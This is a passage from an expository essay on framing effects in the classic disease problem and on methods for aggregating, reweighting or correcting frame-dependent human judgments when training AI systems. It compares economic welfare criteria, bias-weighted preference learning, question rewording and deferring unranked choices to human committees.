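Under the fourth assumption, the 22% of people who chose the sure programme after reading about deaths in the 1981 answers would also have chosen it after reading about survivors. The 28% who gambled after reading about survivors would also have gambled after reading about deaths. So half of the people are consistent, and 22/50 = 44% of them prefer the sure programme. The other half follow the wording. An even mix of the two wordings gives 47% because it averages the consistent half's 44% with an uninformative 50% from the half who follow the wording.

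If people whose choices change with the wording have no real preference, the 44% figure needs no further adjustment. If they do have one, it can't be inferred from these choices, and the share of the whole population that prefers the sure programme could be anywhere from 22% to 72%.

People who follow the wording may have different preferences from everyone else. In Goldin and Reck's data on workplace pensions, employees whose enrolment depended more on the default option were also more likely to prefer being enrolled. Researchers can narrow the range of estimates by comparing people of similar education, age and so on, if those characteristics explain the link between preferences and susceptibility to framing.

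Researchers can also vary how susceptible people are to framing, for example by making some of them memorise a ten-digit number. The time limits in the experiment by Diederich and colleagues roughly illustrate this. By the same arithmetic, about 74% of choices were consistent under the one-second limit and 90% under the three-second limit. Of the choices that the extra time made consistent, about 45% favoured the sure option. This figure depends on the assumption that time affects only susceptibility, which is doubtful because every student completed the slower choices first.

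Describing the options more completely helps more than improving the statistics. In DeKay's experiment with complete descriptions, most people chose the sure option in both frames. On Goldin and Reck's assumptions, 90% of participants were consistent, 72% of the consistent participants preferred the sure option, and the share of all participants who preferred it must lie between 65% and 75%. A designer who collected judgments in this form would have much less disagreement between frames to average out.

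Even this result depends on the fourth assumption. If some people react against the wording, gambling when they read about survivors and choosing the sure option when they read about deaths, the method wrongly counts them as consistent. Without the assumption, as few as 40% of the population might prefer the sure option, although a majority chose it under both wordings. The third assumption can fail too. If people make the same mistake under both wordings, their answers will agree and the method will count the mistake as a preference.

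### Ranking options only where the frames agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, do not average a person's choices across frames. They rank one option above another for a person only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the frame. If the person's choices between the two conflict across frames, the options stay unranked.

This rule requires a way to tell a frame from a real feature of an option. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if someone else took over the decision. A red car is still red when a planner chooses it for you, so its colour is a feature of the car. The time at which you choose does not carry over in the same way, so it is part of the frame. By this test, the word "saved" or "die" in a questionnaire is also part of the frame, because a planner who takes over is no longer answering the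 questionnaire. The cause of the deaths is a feature of the programme, because it stays the same whoever decides.

If a person reverses in the disease problem, the criterion doesn't rank the two programmes. It can still rank other pairs, and prospect theory's value function shows roughly which ones. In the gain frame, the gamble is as good as saving n people for certain when n^0.88 = 1/3 × 600^0.88, so n is about 172. In the loss frame, it is as bad as d certain deaths when d^0.88 = 2/3 × 600^0.88, so d is about 379, which leaves 221 survivors. Under either wording, this person would therefore choose a programme that saves 230 people for certain over the gamble, and the gamble over one that saves 160. If the certain programme saves between 172 and 221 people, the choice depends on the wording. In the disease problem, it saves 200.

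The criterion would have protected the ministry that traded a sure 210 survivors for the gamble and then traded the gamble for a sure 190. It counts neither trade as an improvement, because the person's choices conflict in both, but it ranks 210 certain survivors above 190. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the criterion's rankings never form a cycle, however inconsistent the underlying choices are. They also prove that no other criterion ranks more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

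The drawback is that the criterion doesn't help a ministry with the decision it faces. Adding wordings can only make this worse, since a new wording can break an agreement but can't create one. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow analysts to exclude choices they have good reason to distrust, such as those made under confusion or manipulation. If a designer excluded all the loss-frame choices, the criterion would recommend the sure programme, but only because the designer had already decided which frame to trust.

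### Weighting the frames

Someone who has to choose a programme may want a rule that always gives an answer. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, develop several such rules by treating a person's conflicting frames the way economists treat people with conflicting interests. They assume that one frame is normative but that the planner does not know which.

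This implies that what a person should choose is the same in every frame, whichever one reveals it. If people are right to care about the wording itself, the wording does not count as a frame, and Naik and Reck's method does not apply. Averaging values therefore assumes that the reversal is an error in at least one of the two answers, and leaves open only which one.

A planner can give each frame a weight, either as the probability that it is normative or as a judgment about how much it should count. If the gain frame has weight g, the value of an option is

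g × (value in the gain frame) + (1 − g) × (value in the loss frame).

The sure programme saves 200 people in both frames. The gamble is worth as much as saving 172 people for certain in the gain frame and 221 in the loss frame. Weighting the frames equally gives the gamble a value of about 197, slightly below the sure programme. The gamble has the higher value once the gain frame's weight falls below about 0.44.

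So pooling the 1981 choices equally across the two frames favours the gamble, while averaging these values equally favours the sure programme. Pooling counts how many people chose each option, and the majority for the gamble in the loss frame (78%) was larger than the majority for the sure programme in the gain frame (72%). Averaging also counts the size of the difference in value between the options, and the gamble falls 28 lives short of the sure programme in the gain frame but is only 21 ahead in the loss frame.

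This contrast shows that the two methods can disagree, but it is not a finding about the 1981 respondents, because the value function comes from other people's choices about money. The calculation also uses the stated probabilities. If it used the 1992 decision weights instead, the gamble would be worth about 174 certain survivors in the gain frame and 287 in the loss frame. Averaging the two frames equally would then give about 230, and both methods would favour the gamble.

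Equal weighting is hard to define for frames. Economists who weight people equally have a list of people, but Naik and Reck point out that there is no such list of frames. If a designer tested three wordings about survivors (the gain frame) and one about deaths, and weighted all four equally, the gain frame would get three-quarters of the total weight.

#### When the planner cannot choose weights

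A planner may have no basis for choosing particular weights. Naik and Reck show that if such a planner prefers to hedge, it is reasonable to judge each option by its lowest value across the weights the planner finds plausible. If all weights are plausible, this becomes a worst-case rule, which compares the options by their values in their least favourable frames. The sure programme is worth 200 at worst and the gamble 172, so the planner chooses the sure programme.

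The answer can change if the planner knows a little more. Suppose the planner is confident that the gain frame deserves a weight between 0.1 and 0.4. The gamble is then worth at least 202, and the planner chooses it under the rule.

A planner can also compromise by choosing weights but penalising options whose value varies a lot between frames. One way is to average the logarithms of the values. A planner who gives the gain frame a weight of 0.42 would value the gamble at about 201 by a plain average but only about 199 by this method, and would therefore switch to the sure programme. As the penalty grows without limit, the result approaches the worst-case rule.

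One argument for the plain average starts from a person who does not know which of their frames is normative. If that person follows the standard theory of rational choice under risk, they will maximise their average value. Naik and Reck note that this argument is weak when the behaviour in dispute itself departs from the standard theory, as it may here, and that a person who does not know which frame is normative might prefer to protect themselves against the worst case.

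#### How the unit of measurement affects the answer

These rules assume that values in different frames are comparable. Measuring everything in certain survivors assumes that 200 certain survivors are equally good under either wording. A designer could just as well fix the value of the gamble and ask what chance of saving everyone would be as good as the sure programme. Under the same value function, that chance is 38% in the gain frame and 30% in the loss frame. A third option is to use the value function's own units, including its loss weight of 2.25.

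| Unit | Sure programme (gain, loss) | Gamble (gain, loss) | Equal weights favour | Worst-case rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain survivors | 200, 200 | 172, 221 | Sure programme | Sure programme |
| Chance of saving everyone | 38%, 30% | 33%, 33% | Sure programme | Gamble |
| Value-function units | 106, −439 | 93, −418 | Gamble | Gamble |

The worst-case rule gives opposite answers in the first two rows. It favours whichever programme the designer has used as the standard of measurement, because that programme's value can't fall in an unfavourable frame. Using the rule to be cautious about frames is therefore not the same as being cautious about lives.

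For a unit to be suitable, Naik and Reck require that some starting point be equally good in every frame and that the same improvement from that point be worth the same in every frame. Value-function units fail badly, because the survival of the same 200 people counts as a benefit under one wording and a disaster under the other. These units also reintroduce the loss weight, which doesn't affect choices within either frame but reverses the comparison between them.

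The other two units each meet the conditions if we assume that one option has the same value in both frames, either the guaranteed rescue or the gamble on saving everyone. The two assumptions can't both be true for someone whose choice reverses between frames, because then neither programme's value would change with the wording. Naik and Reck do not claim to have solved this problem, which they compare to the old dispute about measuring one person's welfare against another's.

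### Whether there is a hidden preference to find

The economist Robert Sugden thinks that in much of this work, researchers are looking for consistent preferences that do not exist. Thoma (2020) sets out his argument in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. Many behavioural economists assume that people who choose inconsistently still have consistent underlying preferences, which biases prevent them from acting on. Sugden describes this as imagining a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

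He objects that psychology doesn't support this picture. Shoppers buy more of whatever is at eye level, and the best explanation is that a product's position draws attention to some of its features. The same mechanism explains what shoppers buy when the product is on the bottom shelf, so there is no need to assume an inner agent who knows what the shopper really wanted.

Sugden also doubts that perfect reasoning would produce consistent preferences. Someone who cares about taste, health and cost could reason flawlessly and still trade them off differently in different contexts, as with the imprecise values that McKenzie and colleagues describe. In the disease problem, this could mean that the gamble is worth anywhere between 172 and 221 certain survivors.

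Thoma agrees with most of this and adds a dilemma for anyone who appeals to hidden preferences. If these preferences are real states of mind, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their better judgment, which is implausible. If they are only what people would want under ideal conditions, they may not be what people want now. For example, a person who knew everything might not want to read, but that doesn't justify taking away an ordinary person's books.

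Sugden concludes that economists should stop ranking options for people and rank only sets of options, counting people as better off when they have more to choose from. This does not help a health ministry that must choose one programme for everybody, because it implies only that having both programmes available is better than having one.

Thoma thinks Sugden gives up too much. She defends Bernheim and Rangel's criterion by starting from what people care about for its own sake, such as survival or fairness, instead of from their preferences between options. Each choice is then one way of balancing those concerns. If a person makes the same choice in every context, their concerns probably favour it clearly. If the choice changes with the context and no misunderstanding explains the change, their concerns are probably too imprecise to rank the options, and the options should stay unranked.

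This defence depends on a narrow definition of a mistake, which Thoma takes from a 2016 article by Bernheim. A choice is mistaken if it relies on a view of the options that conflicts with the person's information and the person would otherwise have chosen differently. Someone makes a mistake in this sense if they take the sure programme only because they have forgotten that the other 400 people will die, but not if they have all the facts in mind and give extra weight to a guarantee.

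Bernheim also doubts that people have complete preferences before they choose. He thinks they weigh their concerns only when they need to make a choice, and that the setting affects the weights. If someone will pay $3 for an object in one frame and $5 in another, he concludes that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them, rather than averaging the two to get $4.

For the disease problem, this supports reporting the gamble's worth as a range from 172 to 221 certain survivors rather than as the average, 197. The average would be a sensible estimate if there were a true value and the frames erred by similar amounts in opposite directions. Without a true value, 197 is no better justified than any other number in the range. A ministry may still use an average to reach a decision, as it might use a coin toss, but it should not claim to have found out what people really want.

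Thoma considers a practical reply to Sugden. Even if several ways of balancing one's concerns are reasonable, switching between them can leave a person worse off for certain, so a rational person might pick one and keep to it. This is a good reason for an AI system to choose some set of weights and apply it consistently. But it doesn't justify any particular set because, as Thoma points out, an arbitrary policy does not show what the people the system serves prefer.

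### Choosing for other people

Most of these methods come from economic work on people's choices about their own lives, such as how much to save or what to eat. In the disease problem, students, ministers or data workers decide what happens to 600 other people, so the usual reasons for deferring to the chooser are weaker.

Bernheim gives two such reasons: people's views about their own lives carry special authority because the lives are theirs, and people know their own experiences better than an observer can. Neither reason applies to a respondent's choice between two programmes for strangers. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, likewise applies the presumption in favour of respecting choices only when a choice mainly affects the chooser and the chooser has adequate information and is sufficiently free of bias.

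Respondents' answers may still be useful as moral advice. People can have thoughtful views about what a government owes its citizens, and in a democracy those views should count. But a designer who treats the answers as advice has to consider how good they are, and advice that changes with the wording is less reliable. Averaging the answers is then a way to reduce error rather than to respect each respondent's values.

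Each person at risk has the same 1/3 chance of surviving under either programme if chance decides who benefits, so someone who cares only about their own survival has no reason to prefer either one. Describing the odds as a 1/3 chance of living or a 2/3 chance of dying could make them sound better or worse, but equally so for both programmes. The reversal appears only when someone looks at the group from outside.

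People at risk usually care about others too, which can give them reasons to prefer one programme. For a couple who are both among the 600, the odds are:

| | Both survive | Exactly one survives | Neither survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure programme | 11% | 45% | 44% |
| Gamble | 33% | 0% | 67% |

A couple who could not bear to lose each other might choose the gamble. Parents who want at least one of them to survive for their child would choose the sure programme, which raises the chance of that from 33% to 56%. These are considered reasons about the people involved, and they hold under either wording. A designer could learn more by asking people to imagine being among the 600 and to say who else they would want to survive than by averaging more judgments about strangers.

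The equal chances also show a drawback of averaging. Suppose the sure programme saved only 198 people. With equal weights, the gamble is worth about 197 certain survivors, so a system that uses them would still choose the sure programme. Yet each person's chance of survival would be 33.0%, compared with 33.3% under the gamble. The worst-case rule, measured in certain survivors, would choose a sure programme that saves only 173 people, which cuts everyone's chance to 28.8%. Somebody might defend this as a way to make sure that part of the community survives, but the system could not justify it to any of the 600 as improving their own chances.

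If everyone knows in advance which 200 people the sure programme will save, the prospects are no longer equal, because the other 400 have a chance only under the gamble. A rule that protects whoever has the worst prospects would favour the gamble. The worst-case rule about frames, measured in certain survivors, would still favour the sure programme, because it protects against misjudging what the respondents want and ignores which patients would have no chance.

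## Correcting frame-dependent judgments

Averaging gives the same answer under every wording without settling which judgments were mistaken. A designer who considers the framing effect an error may want to remove it instead, so that the system learns what people would choose if the wording didn't influence them. The designer can apply the correction to the values the system infers from people's choices, the weight of each choice in training, the question people answer, or the system's final recommendation.

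### Correcting the inferred values

*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) develops a method for advisers whose clients choose inconsistently under risk. There are two common ways to measure how much someone values an outcome. In the disease problem, an adviser could ask how many people saved for certain would be as good as a one-third chance of saving all 600, or what chance of saving all 600 would be as good as saving 200 for certain. Expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of rational choice under risk, implies that both questions reveal the same values, but the values inferred from people's answers differ systematically.

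Bleichrodt and colleagues therefore use prospect theory to find out what people value, and expected utility theory to advise them. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, describes the procedure, which has three steps:

1. Fit prospect theory to a person's choices. This gives a value curve, a loss weight and a set of decision weights.
2. Discard the loss weight and the decision weights, and keep the curve.
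3. Multiply the curve's values by the stated probabilities, and recommend the option with the highest total.

In an experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between the two kinds of question. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend it when an adviser can't correct a client's biases in conversation. Developers who train an AI system on thousands of strangers' answers can almost never correct biases that way.

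But the correction does not remove the reversal in the disease problem. The loss weight cancels out within each frame, so removing it has no effect. The procedure keeps the curve, which bends one way for gains and the other way for losses, and this produces the reversal even without the decision weights. The corrected system still recommends the sure programme to an official who writes about survivors and the gamble to one who writes about deaths. Thoma notes in passing that the procedure leaves this kind of reference dependence in place.

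Removing the decision weights narrows the gap between the gamble's worth in the two frames from 113 certain survivors to 49. The gamble is then worth 172 certain survivors in the gain frame and 221 in the loss frame. The sure programme's 200 survivors still fall between these values, so the two frames still favour different programmes.

The designer also has to choose a reference point to get a single recommendation. The table shows the results of the corrected procedure for four possible reference points, using the 1992 curve.

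| Reference point | Sure programme | Gamble | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody survives | 106 | 93 | Sure programme |
| 200 people survive | 0 | −6 | Sure programme |
| 300 people survive | −58 | −50 | Gamble |
| Everybody survives | −195 | −186 | Gamble |

The recommendation switches at a reference point of about 225 survivors. Economists normally use the status quo as the reference point, but in the disease problem that could plausibly be 600 survivors, because everyone is alive today, or zero, because all 600 will die if the ministry does nothing. Choosing between these means choosing which frame to trust, so the designer must already have made the judgment that the procedure was meant to provide.

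### Thoma's objections

Supporters of the procedure can say that it respects people's goals and corrects only how they pursue them. On their view, the curve shows how much a person values each outcome, while the loss weight and decision weights show where the person goes wrong. Thoma thinks this defence fails, even granting that expected utility theory is right about rational choice and prospect theory is right about actual choice.

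Her first objection is that the curve may not measure what people value. A curve defined over outcomes leaves out anything people care about in the gamble itself, such as the probability of avoiding any loss. One person might want only good outcomes, while another might also want to avoid the chance of a disaster for its own sake. If they make the same choices, the procedure gives them the same curve and "corrects" both, although the second person may have made no mistake.

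The loss weight raises the same difficulty. Bleichrodt and colleagues meant to discard only loss aversion that depends on irrelevant rewording. They would count loss aversion as part of a person's real values if that person had a genuine reason to regard losses from the status quo as more serious than equal gains. Thoma replies that the two kinds of loss aversion are hard to separate in practice. She adds that assuming people's real values can't depend on the frame already restricts what they may care about, even though the procedure was meant to respect their goals.

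Some evidence supports the procedure. Thoma cites studies in which curves estimated with prospect theory matched people's direct judgments of how much they valued outcomes when no risk was involved. One of these studies used only two-outcome gambles over monetary gains, so it gives little support for applying the method to deaths.

Her second objection would apply even if the curve were perfect. She imagines a Cookie Monster who values every cookie equally but would rather have 47 cookies for certain than a 50% chance of 100. His cousin also values every cookie equally but prefers the gamble. Neither seems irrational. They differ only in how much risk they will take to get cookies, and expected utility theory allows both attitudes. The correction would make the Cookie Monster choose like his cousin, because it treats every departure from risk neutrality as an error.

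A health minister might think every life equally important and still prefer saving 190 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving 600, because the gamble will probably save nobody. A system that replaced this choice with the gamble would be imposing a different attitude to risk, not correcting the minister's view of what lives are worth.

Thoma's objection draws on the usual case against paternalism, which concerns people's decisions about their own lives. A minister who chooses for 600 strangers has a weaker claim to deference, as the last section argued. But if several attitudes to risk are reasonable, the designer still owes those 600 people a reason for choosing one attitude, and can't justify the choice by calling the others errors.

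Her less interventionist alternative is to use the expected utility model that best fits the person's actual choices. This makes the choices consistent while overriding as few of them as possible, and it can keep much of the person's caution. It works well for someone whose choices break the theory in small ways, but a complete reversal is harder to handle. Suppose someone compares the gamble with every possible number of certain survivors, under both wordings, and chooses as the 1992 curve predicts. An expected utility model needs a single number at which the person switches from the gamble to the sure programme. Setting it at 172 matches all the gain-frame choices but overrides 49 loss-frame choices, while setting it at 221 overrides 49 gain-frame choices instead. Any number in between also overrides 49 choices in total, so the designer can't pick one by minimising overrides.

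For the 1981 respondents as a group, the closest fit is just the pooled result from the last section, which slightly favours the gamble.

### Giving suspect judgments less weight

Instead of correcting the values after fitting them, a designer can reduce the influence of doubtful judgments on the fit. Horter and colleagues do this by giving each comparison its own rationality parameter:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))).

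D is the estimated probability that a bias influenced the person's choice, θ is the threshold at which the choice loses half its weight, and k controls how sharply the weight falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.40 and k was 30, so β falls steeply, from about 0.95 at D = 0.3 to about 0.05 at D = 0.5.

A language model supplies D. For the larger of two datasets, Horter and colleagues showed a small model both responses to a question and asked which was more biased, then asked again with the responses in the opposite order. The score applies to the response the person chose, not the question, so someone with statistical training who answers the Linda problem correctly keeps almost full weight, even though the problem misleads most people.

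Horter and colleagues simulated biased preferences instead of collecting them from people. They took multiple-choice questions from two existing collections, reduced each question to one "correct" and one "biased" response, and marked the biased response as preferred three times out of four. They then trained language models on these preferences and tested the models on new questions. In the larger collection, CogBias, models trained with any fixed β gave the correct response less than 2% of the time. The model trained with a variable β gave it 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any training. In the smaller collection, BRU, the figures were 49.2% for the variable β and about 10% for the fixed values, but the test had only 21 questions.

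The result depends heavily on the detector. For 21 of the 29 types of bias in CogBias, the detector picked out the biased response more than 85% of the time, and the trained model's accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For four types, the detector did little better than chance, and accuracy rose by one point at most.

These are impressive results for biases with a known right answer. BRU covers eight biases, including anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and the conjunction fallacy (the Linda problem), but not framing. CogBias is broader, but Horter and colleagues do not single out framing when they discuss its results, so we can infer little from the overall accuracy about how the method would handle a framing effect.

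The source of the "correct" responses matters more. BRU came with an answer key. For CogBias, Horter and colleagues used the collection's own bias measure, treating the least biased option as correct and the most biased as wrong. Either approach works only if someone has already decided in which direction the error lies. That is easy for the Linda problem, but for the disease problem someone would have to choose one programme as the correct answer.

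### What one answer can reveal

Neither of the usual answers to the disease problem is wrong by itself, so any error lies in the combination. A detector that scores one comparison at a time can't check the combination, so its score for each answer is a guess. The table shows how much the results depend on that guess, assuming that the reward model receives the wording and fits the 1981 answers fully, and that the detector uses the settings from the main experiment. D is 0.3 for answers the detector rates as reliable, 0.4 for those it rates as uncertain, and 0.5 for those it rates as suspect.

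| What the detector suspects | Sure programme's score advantage, gain frame | Sure programme's score advantage, loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.99 | −1.33 |
| Unsure about every answer | +1.89 | −2.53 |
| The usual answer in each frame | −2.75 | +2.39 |
| Only the gamble in the loss frame | +0.99 | +2.39 |

General suspicion makes the framing effect larger. With a lower β, the fitting procedure treats the respondents as noisier, and a 72% majority among noisy people implies a bigger difference in the underlying scores. (Ordinary training stops before a full fit, so the real change would be smaller.)

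A detector that recognises the famous problem and flags the textbook answer in each frame as a likely error reverses the framing effect. The system now recommends the gamble to officials who write about survivors and the sure programme to those who write about deaths, because it has learned almost entirely from the minority in each frame who didn't give the textbook answer. Only the last detector produces a consistent recommendation, and it does so by assuming that only the loss frame misleads people.

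In one variation, Horter and colleagues set β by how likely the question was to induce bias, ignoring which response the person chose. Accuracy on BRU was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β. Knowing that a question tends to mislead people does not help unless the detector can also identify which answers are biased. People agree that the disease problem tends to mislead, but not on which answers to it are biased.

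The method becomes more useful if the designer also removes the wording from the reward model's input. If the detector flags the usual answer in each frame as suspect, the model then learns mostly from the 22% who chose the sure programme despite reading about deaths and the 28% who gambled despite reading about survivors. Goldin and Reck count these people as consistent. The fitted scores slightly favour the gamble, by about 0.26. The method then relies on Goldin and Reck's assumptions, including the doubtful one that nobody reacts against the wording.

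It would be better to ask each person under both wordings and give the detector both answers. The detector could then find the people who reverse and give less weight to both their answers, without deciding which was wrong. The system would learn mainly from people whose view does not depend on the frame. That view may not represent everyone else's, and if the others have no settled view, there may be nothing to represent.

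Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose another way to decide how much a judgment should count. They would treat many biases as a sensible use of limited time and attention, and give more weight to decisions that people reach after longer deliberation. This is attractive in general because it gives the designer a reason to discount some choices without knowing the right answers. It is less promising for framing effects, because in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, philosophers who were made to wait and reflect showed as large an effect as those who were not.

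Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's explicit choices risks paternalism. They respond that they do so only where many psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. The disease problem has been the subject of more experiments than almost any other, but those experiments show that the two groups disagree, not which group a system should discount.

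### Changing the question

A designer can also try to collect better judgments in the first place. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether people can be led to answer the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. Participants learned a simple game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short routes.

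An algorithm might assume that people prefer the route that collects more points, or the route whose decisions fall less far short of the best possible play. These standards can conflict, since a vehicle can pick up coins while driving away from the goal. The researchers tried to get people to judge by one standard or the other, and compared them with people they hadn't tried to influence.

| Intervention | People in each group | Shift towards counting points | Shift towards judging decisions |
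|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant score for each route | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach people to calculate the score | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small but significant | Small, not significant |

Rewording meant replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or about decision-making. It takes the least effort of the four and is the hardest to control. In a version of the game with an element of chance, neither reworded question moved people significantly towards its intended standard, and one moved them significantly towards the other. The groups were very small, so the failures and the successes are equally uncertain.

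Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that these interventions change how people express their values, not the values themselves. This is easy to believe in the game, because the researchers had taught everyone what each coin and move was worth. They could also check whether the changed answers helped an algorithm recover those values, and in most cases the answers did. But nobody has taught the public what a guaranteed rescue is worth compared with a chance of saving everyone. If a designer trained people to count expected survivors, their answers would become more consistent, but the system would be learning the rule the designer had taught them.

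Showing people the expected number of survivors would not help either, since it is 200 for both programmes. Many would presumably say that they couldn't choose. The researchers discarded "can't tell" answers in the game, but for the disease problem that may be the most informative answer a person can give.

A more modest change is to show each person both wordings and describe what happens to all 600 people under each programme. This gives people the facts that a single frame leaves implicit, without teaching them how to weigh those facts. DeKay's results suggest that this would remove more than half of the framing effect, and that a majority would choose the sure option under either wording. Of the corrections considered here, this one has the best evidence, and it doesn't require a theory of which frame is right.

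The form should also let people say that the programmes are equally good or that they can't rank them. Asking again with 201 certain survivors instead of 200 would help tell these two answers apart.

### Revising the finished answer

A developer who can't change the training data can correct the system's output. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) does this with a series of extra instructions. The language model first answers the request as it stands, then rewrites the request in the opposite frame. Next, it compares the two versions and writes a short guideline for answering both fairly and consistently. Finally, it revises its first answer to follow the guideline. This takes four calls to the model instead of one.

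Lim and colleagues tested positive and negative wordings of social stereotypes and of decisions about people of different genders and races. For example, "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" express much the same stereotype. They measured how biased a model was under each wording and called the difference its framing disparity. Across eight small models, DeFrame reduced framing disparity by an average of 92% and bias by 93% in a question-answering test about stereotypes.

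The improvement was uneven. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the disparity fell from 12.3 points to 0.2 on questions about disability, but only from 3.9 to 2.5 on questions about gender. In a separate test of harmful responses, the same model's disparity fell from 3.1 points to 1.7.

None of these tests involved choices about lives. In the stereotype test, the questions left out the facts needed to choose between two people, so the correct answer was always "unknown". A model that thinks harder about either wording has a fixed answer to move towards, and its two answers become consistent because both become correct. The disease problem has no such answer, so a model that first recommends the sure programme to one official and the gamble to another could reread both requests, write two sensible guidelines, and either keep both recommendations or swap them.

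Lim and colleagues' idea of generating the opposite wording is still useful, because a system could answer the request under both wordings and compare its recommendations. If they agree, it can give the recommendation with more confidence. If they disagree, the decision depends on the wording, and the system can tell the official so before anyone acts on it.

### What to correct towards

Every correction so far either leaves the reversal in place or needs an external target. The simplest target is risk neutrality about lives, which means that a system should rank programmes only by the expected number of survivors. If chance decides who benefits, this also gives each person at risk the best possible chance of living, so the system could justify its choice to any one of the 600. But risk neutrality makes the disease problem an exact tie, so one additional survivor under either programme would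 decide between two very different options. It also rules out the minister's caution by assumption, although people can value all lives equally without accepting that only the expected number of survivors matters.

Another target is the attitude people show when the wording favours neither side. Yeo looked for it in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, a study of what people think morality requires. Participants imagined a ship's captain who finds 50 people awaiting rescue in a storm. For some participants, the captain could save exactly 45 people or take a 90% chance of saving all 50; for others, the captain could save exactly 5 or take a 10% chance of saving all 50. Participants read how many people would live and how many would die in each outcome, and a lottery would decide whom the certain option saved. A second case used the same numbers for a toxic gas release.

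Participants could answer that the captain must choose the certain rescue, must choose the risky one, or may choose either. Yeo treats these as the moral versions of risk aversion, risk-seeking and risk neutrality. Most earlier studies asked people which option they preferred, and Yeo points out that this is a different question. A squeamish person may prefer to avoid an option they believe is morally required.

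In both cases, people's answers were statistically compatible with an equal three-way split (p = 0.065 for the rescue and p = 0.081 for the gas), though risk aversion was the least popular. The answers did not detectably depend on whether the chance of success was 10% or 90%. When Yeo asked about extending one person's life instead of saving many people, the answers again split about evenly for an antidote, but risk neutrality was clearly the most common answer for a toxic gas.

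By contrast, most of DeKay's participants who read complete descriptions chose the sure option. But they had to pick an option, while Yeo's participants could say that either was acceptable. Someone who thinks the captain may do either might choose the sure option when forced to pick. If so, many people in DeKay's majority would not object to the gamble, and a designer should not read their choices as a demand for caution.

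Yeo's evidence is limited because about half of the participants failed an attention check, leaving only 201 usable answers in the main study. The chances of success were also 10% and 90% rather than one in three, and the wording may not have been fully neutral, since it named the survivors first and put the deaths in brackets. Yeo set framing effects aside because he took complete descriptions to remove them, but DeKay's larger experiment found that such descriptions remove only part of the effect. Still, nothing here suggests that people would share an attitude to risk if framing had no effect, and a designer who removes the influence of wording may find three groups with different moral views.

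In that situation, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, designers should make an AI system follow standards suited to its social role instead of looking for a preference to match. The people the system affects should negotiate those standards. A system that advises a health ministry would follow rules for that job, much as a doctor follows professional rules that no single patient wrote. Ministers, doctors and members of the public could agree, for example, that the system must always report both survivors and deaths, and never recommend a programme that gives everyone at risk a worse chance of survival than an available alternative.

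The second of these rules would stop the system from choosing 198 certain survivors over the gamble, which it would do if it weighted the frames equally. An agreed standard can also settle questions that evidence can't, such as how many expected survivors a guarantee is worth, and no one has to claim to have discovered what people secretly wanted. The ministry could publish the standard, and people could object to it.

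The proposal does not fully remove framing effects, because the negotiators would still have to read their options in some wording. A committee that discusses "acceptable deaths" might settle on a different rule from one that discusses "guaranteed rescues". The negotiators should see each proposed rule under both wordings, with worked cases, before they agree to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad research agenda rather than a decisive argument for any one thesis. Agreement on risk to lives could well be difficult to reach, and the three camps in Yeo's study might agree only that the system should leave such choices to someone else.

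### Leaving the programmes unranked

A standard reward model can't leave a choice open in this way, because it gives each programme a single score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations that allow for incomplete preferences, such as one that gives an option a range of values.

For the gamble, that range is the 172 to 221 certain survivors from the last section. The system can make a recommendation when the sure programme's number of survivors falls outside the range. Otherwise, it reports that the available judgments do not settle the choice and refers it to a person. In the disease problem, the sure programme saves 200 people, which is near the middle of the range, so changing 200 to 201 would still leave the choice to a person.

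Nobody yet has the evidence needed to set the width of the range. The 1992 curve comes from choices about money, and adding the decision weights would more than double the range. A designer could estimate the range directly by collecting judgments about lives, using complete descriptions and many different numbers of people certain to survive, and would probably find a narrower one. A narrow range would be more useful because a system that refers every difficult decision gives the ministry little help.

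Referral also takes time, and people may die while the ministry deliberates. The range gives a rough idea of how long to wait. Picking the gamble when the gain frame is right would lose the equivalent of 28 certain survivors (200 − 172), and picking the sure programme when the loss frame is right would lose the equivalent of 21 (221 − 200). Once waiting is likely to lose more than 28 survivors, it does more harm than either mistake, and the system should fall back on a choice the ministry agreed to in advance.

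The person who receives the referral is as susceptible to framing as anyone else. If the system passes on the official's original sentence about deaths, that person will probably approve the gamble. The referral should include both descriptions of each programme, who would have a chance of survival under each programme, and a note that people's answers tend to change with the wording.

It should also go to a body that keeps a record of its decisions. If a different official answers each referral, the officials could together make the same two trades that lost the ministry twenty lives when the system copied people's judgments. A standing committee could avoid this by deciding how to treat all outbreaks of this kind before it knows how the next report will be worded.
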